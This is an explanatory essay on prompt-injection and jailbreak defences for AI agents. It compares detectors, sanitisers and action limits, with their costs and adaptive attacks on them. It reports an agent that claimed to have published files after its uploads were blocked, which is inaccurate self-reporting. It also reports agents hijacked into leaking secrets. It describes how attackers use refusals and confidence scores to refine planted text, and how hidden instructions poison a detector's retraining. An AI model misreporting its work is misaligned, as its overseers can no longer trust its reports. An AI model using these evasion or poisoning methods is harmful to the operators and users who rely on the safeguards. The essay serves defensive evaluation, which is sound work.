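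The choice of test also affects whether MELON is worth using. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it lowered the completion rate on ordinary tasks by 16.5 percentage points. If one task in 10,000 contains the standard attack, MELON is worth using when a hijacked agent does at least 5,500 times as much harm as a failed task. If the attacker has refined the planted text as the search did, that ratio rises to about 15,000, because MELON then prevents only 11 attacks in 100. That estimate rests on about nine cases, so the true ratio could be much higher or lower.

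Other researchers have found smaller gaps between static and adaptive results. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence on a small Qwen3 model. On average, the static attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. PIGuard, MELON and Meta SecAlign did best against static attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time.

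### Repairs and limits on actions

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 defences, but none was a paraphraser or sanitiser, so it provides no direct evidence about repair. Nasr and colleagues also left out systems such as CaMeL that plan before reading anything untrusted, because the attack was bound to fail in most of the cases they had chosen.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds. The attacker writes a planted text, sees how many times it worked, and has a language model diagnose the failures and write a new version. The attacker gets six rounds and doesn't know which defence is running or what the user will ask.

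On GPT-4o-mini, this raised the attacker's success rate against DataFilter, a sanitiser that uses a language model, from 12.6% to 33.4%. With no defence the same attacker succeeded 52.4% of the time, so the sanitiser still stopped more than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Against PIGuard, the attacker's success rate rose from 0% to 28%. Against DRIFT, which limits the agent's actions but has a language model judge some of them, it rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. ROPE and CaMeL trace where each value came from, so rewording a planted text doesn't help the attacker as long as their rules are right.

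Ma and colleagues also grouped the results by how precisely the user had specified the task. PIGuard missed 17% of attacks when the user had specified the action and its details, and 54% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. In the second case, a planted request can fit in with the task, because the user has asked the agent to follow the document's requests. An operator whose customers often delegate in this way should test such tasks separately, since an average over all tasks would hide the difference.

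A safeguard outside the model can work even when the model fails. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine versions of a system. Every version that relied on the model to protect the secrets eventually leaked them. The one version that leaked nothing, in 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it. Like the rule about the word "purple", this check depends on knowing exactly what must not appear, so program code can't check for bad advice in the same way.

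### What each response tells the attacker

A refusal shows an attacker that the detector caught the wording, so the attacker can keep changing it until the refusals stop and then attack the model. In the tests of filters by Nasr and colleagues, the search also had access to the detector's confidence score. This score reveals progress before any attempt gets through, so an operator has good reason to keep it private.

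Whether the attacker receives this information depends on the attack. Someone trying a jailbreak sees the refusal at once. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page doesn't see the warning that another person's agent displays, but may be able to open an account with the same product and test the instruction there.

Silent repair reveals less because the attacker sees an ordinary answer and can't tell whether the system deleted the planted text or the model ignored it. Each case calls for a different change to the attack. The experts who attacked CommandSans could see the deletions, but hiding them isn't enough protection. The attacker in *AutoDojo* saw only whether its attempts succeeded and still nearly tripled the success rate against DataFilter.

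Majority voting hides an attacker's partial progress. Suppose a chatbot answers ten altered copies of a prompt, and a jailbreak must work on at least six to succeed. If it has an independent 10% chance of working on each copy, it succeeds about once in 7,000 tries. Doubling that chance to 20% raises the success rate only to about once in 160, so an attacker who sees just the final answer may not notice the improvement. At 40% per copy, the jailbreak succeeds 17% of the time, and at 60% it succeeds 63% of the time. However, an attacker who can run a copy of the model can count how many of the ten answers were jailbroken. A consistency check that raises an alarm also reveals more than a vote, because the alarm shows that the attack worked on some copies but not others.

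Some products also display the model's reasoning. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps an attacker on 100 simulated tasks. Gemini 4 Argon resisted a weaker Gemini model, which had 150 tries per task, on all 100 tasks when Argon's reasoning was hidden and on 92 when it was visible. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the number of tasks on which it resisted fell from 73 to 61 when its reasoning was visible.

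Feedback of any kind makes repeated attempts more useful to an attacker. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Jain, Hartmann and Li let AI attackers read a model's earlier replies and change tactics, while the model treated each message as new. The attackers' opening messages succeeded at most 1% of the time, but over several rounds they won 108 of 945 contests, or 11.4%. Part of that increase comes from having more tries.

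The models also had different weaknesses, which an average hides. *Adaptive Adversaries* reports that, in a larger repeat of two scenarios, Claude Opus 4.6 gave away a secret in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. When the attacker invented an official-looking decision about a research paper, Gemini accepted it in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. A test that gives the attacker only one goal could therefore rank two models in either order, depending on the goal.

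### Attacks that aim to cause false alarms

A tester should also measure how easily an attacker can block honest users by triggering the detector. To do this, the tester can plant material designed to trigger it and count how many of the users' tasks fail. Detectors that learn from new attacks are also vulnerable to a slower method of blocking users.

In a scheme called Rapid Response, the operator collects jailbreaks that got past a detector, has a language model write variations on them, and retrains the detector on the results. It is one of the safeguards Anthropic uses for its models. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) hid instructions inside the jailbreaks. When prompted for variations, the language model followed the hidden instructions and produced harmless prompts of the attacker's choosing, which then entered the training data labelled as attacks.

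Poisoning 1% of the training data required 18 of about 900 jailbreaks. After one attack, the detector flagged every exam question formatted as HTML, the code used for web pages, but fewer than 0.3% of the same questions in other formats. Another attack made it flag 98% of questions about professional law. A third made it flag 95% of prompts that mentioned ChatGPT but under 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. A company could use this method against a competitor.

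A narrow attack barely changes the overall false alarm rate. If one prompt in 1,000 contains HTML and the detector flags every such prompt, the overall rate rises by about 0.1 percentage points. An operator who retrains a detector should therefore compare false alarms before and after retraining by subject, format and company name, using prompts that were not used in training. Broader attacks are easier to notice. After retraining with 5% of the data poisoned, the detector flagged 39% to 50% of ordinary prompts in four collections, compared with at most 3.2% after retraining on clean data.

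An attacker who can add to a detector's training data can also make it miss attacks. Huang and colleagues took harmless prompts about a chosen subject, removed the subject, and got the altered prompts into the training data labelled as attacks. The detector apparently learned to treat the subject's presence as a sign of safety. In one case it missed 96% of harmful requests that mentioned the subject.

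Screening the collected jailbreaks with another language model caught about 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. Using Meta SecAlign to write the variations stopped the attack on law questions completely. But Huang and colleagues wrote their hidden instructions in advance and did not adapt them to either defence. An adaptive search has beaten Meta SecAlign in 96% of cases.

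### AI agents as testers

Few operators can hire a team of researchers to attack their system, but AI agents can do some of the work. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to measure how well agents can break defences for image classifiers. An agent receives a defence's code and the paper describing it, and must write a program that produces images the defence gets wrong. The benchmark has 51 defence implementations from real research and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course.

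Published defences are hard to check. Carlini and colleagues chose 211 papers with public code, and after a few hours' work on each they could run the code from only 46.

In the first version of the benchmark, from March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the real defences. In the July version, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% and that several agents combined broke 37%, along with 87% of the course exercises. Success on the exercises is a poor predictor of success on the real defences. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 75% of the exercises, nearly as many as Opus 4, but only 13% of the real defences.

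The July 2025 scores appear to be the latest, as the benchmark's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Sonnet 3.7. Several generations of stronger models have come out since, so 37% is probably far below what agents can do now. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents devised attack methods that beat more than 30 existing ones. Against a model built to apply safety rules, the new methods succeeded on up to 80% of a set of requests about weapons, while the existing methods reached 50% at most. The new methods need access to the model's internals.

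Stronger models are also better at attacking through text alone. Kurakin and colleagues ran 16 attacking agents that shared notes on what had worked. Gemini 4 Argon resisted the attacks on all 100 tasks when any of three weaker Gemini models controlled the agents. When Argon itself controlled them, it resisted on 87 tasks after 150 tries and on 66 after the full 320. A perfect score therefore goes out of date as attackers get better models, and an operator needs to repeat the test with each new generation of models.

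These tests left out step three of the procedure, because Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the defences outside the model. The attackers' goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the task, which a model may resist less than harmful ones. In a smaller test with the outside defences on, a similar attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 AgentDojo cases, with at most 25 tries per case. That model had resisted attack on only one of the 100 simulated tasks.

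### How strong an attacker to assume

Critics can object that no real attacker has unlimited computing power and a copy of the defence's code. Most of the planted instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web were crude and fixed, and a static test may predict the damage they do quite well. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

They reply that they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much it costs to break. Ciphers also depend on limited computing power, but breaking a good one would take more than any existing technology can provide. A defence that fails after a day on a cluster of rented processors offers far less protection, and the price of the attack will probably fall.

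The attacks also took far fewer tries than "unlimited" suggests. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, half of the successful searches against MELON needed no more than 20 tries, and half of those against PIGuard needed no more than 46. The attacker in *AutoDojo* had six rounds and no knowledge of the defence. That attacker's advantage may be smaller against newer models, since *APEX* found that it added little to AgentDojo's original attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

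The operator partly controls how many tries a real attacker gets. A chat service can suspend an account after a run of flagged prompts. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard forced an attacker to make 46 tries instead of 13, and the extra tries may be enough to expose the account. The operator of a web agent has less control, because an attacker can test attacks on a private copy of a similar agent, plant only the one that works, and wait for other people's agents to read it.

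## Choosing and combining the strategies

An operator can compare the three strategies by estimating what each costs per input. As before, *b* is the base rate and *L* the cost of a breach. *W* now covers any spoiled piece of honest work, not just a wrongful block, and *m* is the share of all attacks that succeed despite the defence. Each strategy has its own *m*. The expected costs are

reject: (1 − *b*) × *f* × *W* + *b* × *m* × *L*

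repair: (1 − *b*) × *g* × *W* + *b* × *m* × *L*

tolerate: *c* + (1 − *b*) × *e* × *W* + *b* × *m* × *L*.

Here *f* is the false alarm rate, *g* is the share of harmless inputs that repair damages badly enough to spoil the work, *e* is the share for which the tolerant system reaches a wrong outcome, and *c* accounts for the compute used by the extra runs. A small text cleaner uses almost no compute, but an image purifier that takes seconds per picture would also need a term like *c*.

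### A million tool results a day

Suppose a company's agents read a million tool results a day, such as emails and web pages, and ten of them contain an attack. With no defence, half the attacks would succeed. A spoiled piece of work costs $1, a breach costs $10,000, and an extra run of the model costs one cent.

| | Reject | Repair everything | Tolerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless results that go wrong | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
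| Daily cost of those | $4,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
| Daily cost of extra runs | None | None | $10,000 |
| Attacks that succeed | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| Daily cost of breaches | $5,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Total per day | $9,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 |

Doing nothing would cost $50,000 a day, so any of the three is worth having, and repair is slightly the cheapest.

These figures are illustrative, though some have a basis in tests. The 0.4% comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that a classifier checking the coding agent's actions wrongly blocked that share of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. The 5% assumes that a detector catches 90% of attacks and that half of the rest succeed. In static tests, attacks succeeded about 3% of the time against CommandSans and 1% against MELON. The 0.1% for tolerance is optimistic, since MELON stopped 9% of harmless tasks. At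 five tool results per task, that is nearly 2% of results, or about $19,000 a day.

The harm per breach is the figure most likely to change the ranking, because operators know it least well. Doing nothing is cheapest when that harm is below about $900, rejection from there to $5,000, repair from $5,000 to $30,000, and tolerance above $30,000.

The choice is much more sensitive to the damage per repair. If cleaning spoils more than 0.6% of harmless results instead of 0.5%, rejection becomes the better option. PISanitizer made the agent fail 11 more tasks in every 100. At five results per task, that means spoiling about 2.3% of results, so it would be far too destructive to run on everything here.

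Tolerance becomes the cheapest option if an extra run costs less than 0.6 cents. An operator can get the same effect by making the extra run only before an action that could do harm. If 2% of tool results lead to such an action, the extra runs cost $200 a day instead of $10,000, and tolerance costs $2,200 in total. Anthropic's classifier saves money in a similar way, by skipping edits inside the user's project and actions that only read files.

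If one result in a hundred contains an attack, the same million results contain 10,000 attacks. Rejection then costs about $5 million a day, repair $3 million and tolerance $1 million. The ordinary costs hardly matter at this rate, and tolerance is cheaper than repair whenever a breach costs more than about $30. But tolerance still allows 100 breaches a day, so the operator should probably remove the agent's dangerous tools.

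All of this assumes that the success rates stay the same. If attackers adapt until 30% of attacks succeed against each defence, breaches cost the same $30,000 under all three. Rejection is then cheapest because its other costs are the lowest, at $4,000 a day, compared with $5,000 for repair and $11,000 for tolerance, including the extra runs.

### Repairing only what a detector flags

Datta and colleagues point out that discarding a 50-page financial report over one planted sentence makes it useless to the user. Repairing every document avoids this, and Geng and colleagues found that PISanitizer raised the share of tasks completed under attack from 40% to 67%. But cleaning also lowers the completion rate by 11 points when there is no attack. Judged by completed tasks alone, cleaning everything is therefore worthwhile only if at least about 29% of tasks are under attack.

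Gated repair cleans only what a detector flags. *CodeSentinel* (2026) describes a defence of this kind for coding assistants. It runs checks that need little compute before those that need more, then removes all the flagged content in a single step.

In the example, suppose the gate is the detector from the first column. It flags 4,000 harmless results, and the cleaner spoils half of them, at a cost of $2,000, because text that looks like an instruction sets off both. Each of the nine flagged attacks has a 3% chance of surviving the cleaning, and the one missed attack has a 50% chance of getting through, for an average of 0.77 breaches a day. The total cost is $9,700, which is worse than either plain rejection or repairing everything.

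An operator who switches from blocking to cleaning should also lower the detector's threshold, because a false flag now costs less. If the gate catches 98% of attacks and flags 2% of harmless results, leading to 3,000 spoiled ones, breaches fall to about 0.39 a day and the total cost falls to $6,900.

### What a flag should trigger

A task can continue after a block. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. Because each retry also gives a hijacked agent another attempt to get past the classifier, the system hands over to a person after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. If a false alarm costs five cents in retries instead of $1, rejection in the example costs $5,200 a day, less than any column in the table.

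A system can also respond to a flag by removing a permission. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a system that disables destructive tools when it detects an attack, and network tools as well if the danger level rises. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) suggests an "untrusted mode" in which the agent may read a suspicious passage but can't, for instance, leave the page. If one flagged task in ten needs the missing permission, false alarms cost $400 a day instead of $4,000. Some flagged attacks may still succeed without the permission, for example by misleading the user in the agent's answer. Removing the permission is better than blocking outright as long as these make up less than about 8% of the flagged attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

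When a system asks the user whether to proceed, people approve many requests that they should refuse. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt describing the next action, the volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took about 16 seconds per decision. A display that traced where the data came from cut unsafe approvals to 24%, but decisions took 33 seconds and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. A plain chronological log of the same facts did almost as well, with 32% of unsafe requests approved, and the study was too small to show that the difference between the log and the tracing display was real.

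At those rates, blocking flagged results is cheaper than asking about them once a breach costs more than about $1,300 with the ordinary prompt, or $2,100 with the better display. At $10,000 per breach, the unsafe approvals cost far more than blocking the false alarms would.

### The burden of confirmation requests

Real users probably do worse than those volunteers, because almost every request they see is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In the company's experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

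The comparison may favor the classifier, because Anthropic makes it and the testers had no code of their own to lose. Those facts less easily explain the decline over a session, which is consistent with reports from ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking.

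Standing rules, which people set once in advance, can reduce the number of approval requests, but they may also let more overreach through. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested such rules with 113 people without a software background, who supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions. Rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the people with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who judged every action. Most people with rules had chosen "ask" for most categories, so they still had to make many of the decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

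Another way to ask less often is to ask only when untrusted content has influenced an action. In a simulation that relied on assumptions about reviewers, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that this cut attack success from 23.1% to 8.7%, with 0.57 requests per harmless task. For the company in the example, at five results per task, that would still require 114,000 requests and over 500 hours of people's time each day. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which also relies on assumptions, in this case about how fatigue works, concludes that fewer requests help only if the remaining ones matter. Payments to new recipients and permanent deletions are good candidates for these requests, since a user can often recognise a wrong one at a glance.

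### When a second layer helps

If two layers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of attacks, the share that both miss is

*p*₁ × *p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With independent layers ρ is zero and the miss rates simply multiply, which is the usual argument for stacking defences.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of checks on 560 dangerous agent actions. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. Both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. Judges from different companies also missed some of the same actions. A list of fixed text patterns missed 13.4% on its own, but the list and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors.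 The two methods mostly missed different actions. The pattern list could not replace a judge, however, because it missed 53% of the dangerous actions in an unfamiliar area.

Improving one layer also does not always make the stack safer. When Yang added patterns for cloud services to the list, the list alone missed 20% fewer attacks, but every stack of three judges already caught the attacks the new patterns caught.

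If the layers fail independently on a fixed list of attacks, that is weak evidence of how well they would stop an attacker who searches for an attack that every layer misses. A joint miss rate of 1.3% shows that such attacks exist. Even someone who tried varied attacks at random would have an even chance of success after about 53 attempts.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors for CIFAR-10 photographs and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. An attacker who knew all three still succeeded every time, and the average change to the image had to grow only from 0.11 to 0.18, which was still invisible. This was partly because one attack often worked on several detectors. At least 92% of the images designed to beat either of two trained detector networks also fooled the third detector, which compared images with the training data.

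Combining feature squeezing's two simplifications didn't reliably help either. On digits, the attacker needed changes 23% larger to beat the combination than to beat the stronger simplification alone. On photographs, the attacker needed smaller changes to beat the combined alarm than to beat one of the simplifications used alone as a repair (0.60 compared with 0.95).

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran a similar test on jailbreak defences around Vicuna, an old and weakly protected model. They attacked four pairs of defences, each as a combined system, and no pair did better than its stronger member. A stack of six let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for its best member and 47% predicted from testing the six separately. Adding a strong guard model cut the figure to 2%, but the guard model alone let through only 3%. The other six layers therefore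 added almost no protection, while the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts refused rose from 26% to 83%.

### Layers that undo each other

One layer can also reopen a path that another has closed. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) studied a coding agent with three controls. A guard checked each proposed action, a sandbox cut the agent off from the network, and a mediator outside the sandbox sent any request the guard approved.

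With the sandbox alone, none of 36 attacked runs did harm, but the agent finished only 12 of 24 harmless runs because the others needed to upload something. With the guard and mediator added, the agent finished all 24, but it leaked secrets in four attacked runs because the guard checked each request's destination but not its contents. SPILLWAY's destination check has the same gap.

Singh and Srinivasa then blocked any upload containing a complete line from a secret file. Two leaks remained, both on a task where the agent sent the secret value without its label. In a separate test, a rule that allowed only one fixed public message stopped both attacks but also both harmless uploads, because the agent had written a line break in an unexpected way. A version that ignored such formatting allowed the harmless uploads and still stopped the attacks. These results come from a few runs of one small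 model with no adaptive attacker, but even one leak shows that approving an upload's destination doesn't protect its contents.

Layers are more likely to help if an attack on one can't reach the next. Anthropic's action classifier never reads tool results or the agent's own explanations, so a planted instruction can't address it directly. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models protected by the classifier and its companion probe. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without those two layers, so the test provides little evidence of how much they add.

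Combining imperfect defences may still limit the damage. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, each defence that relied on the model to keep secrets had a worst leak of at least 0.9 when used alone, on a severity scale up to 1. A stack that relied on the model in the same way still leaked, but its worst leak scored 0.10.

### What to monitor after deployment

An operator can't spot a failing detector from production traffic alone. If the detection rate in the example fell from 90% to 70%, the detector would catch seven attacks a day instead of nine, a difference that is hard to notice among 4,000 false alarms. An operator who plants 100 harmless test attacks a week and counts how many the system stops would easily notice a fall from 90 to 70. The tests have to keep changing because attackers adapt. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language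 Models*, one defence leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277 rounds, as the attacker learned.

The operator should repeat the tests whenever the model behind a defence changes, and record which version handled each call. Yang requested one model as a judge and received a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, there was no other sign of the change.

When a system rejects suspicious inputs, a rise in flags can come from an attack or from a new kind of honest work. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) advises treating an unusual spike as a possible attack. A steady stream of blocks doesn't show that the detector works either. Anthropic reports that one customer saw a block in about 10% of sessions, and takes this as evidence that the classifier was "doing real work". But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%,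 sessions of 26 harmless actions would be blocked just as often. A clearer sign of failure is that reviewers confirm almost none of the flags in some subject while its users look for ways around the filter.

Failed repairs are hard to notice because the user gets an answer either way. An operator can keep a record of deletions and have people read a sample. The operator can also run a small share of tasks twice in a sandbox, with and without cleaning. If the cleaned runs finish fewer tasks, or users keep supplying details that were in the original document, the cleaner is removing too much. If a planted test instruction still influences the agent after cleaning, the cleaner is missing text it should remove.

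A system that votes over several runs is becoming unreliable when test attacks start to succeed in most of the runs, even if the final answer is still right. More disagreement between runs on harmless inputs usually means the alterations are too strong for the current model. Where people confirm actions, the warning signs are approval rates near 100%, falling decision times and users turning the requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start with permission checks bypassed.

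For limits on actions, the operator should check what actually left the system. The strict message rule blocked four uploads by Singh and Srinivasa's agent, but each time the agent reported that it had published the file.
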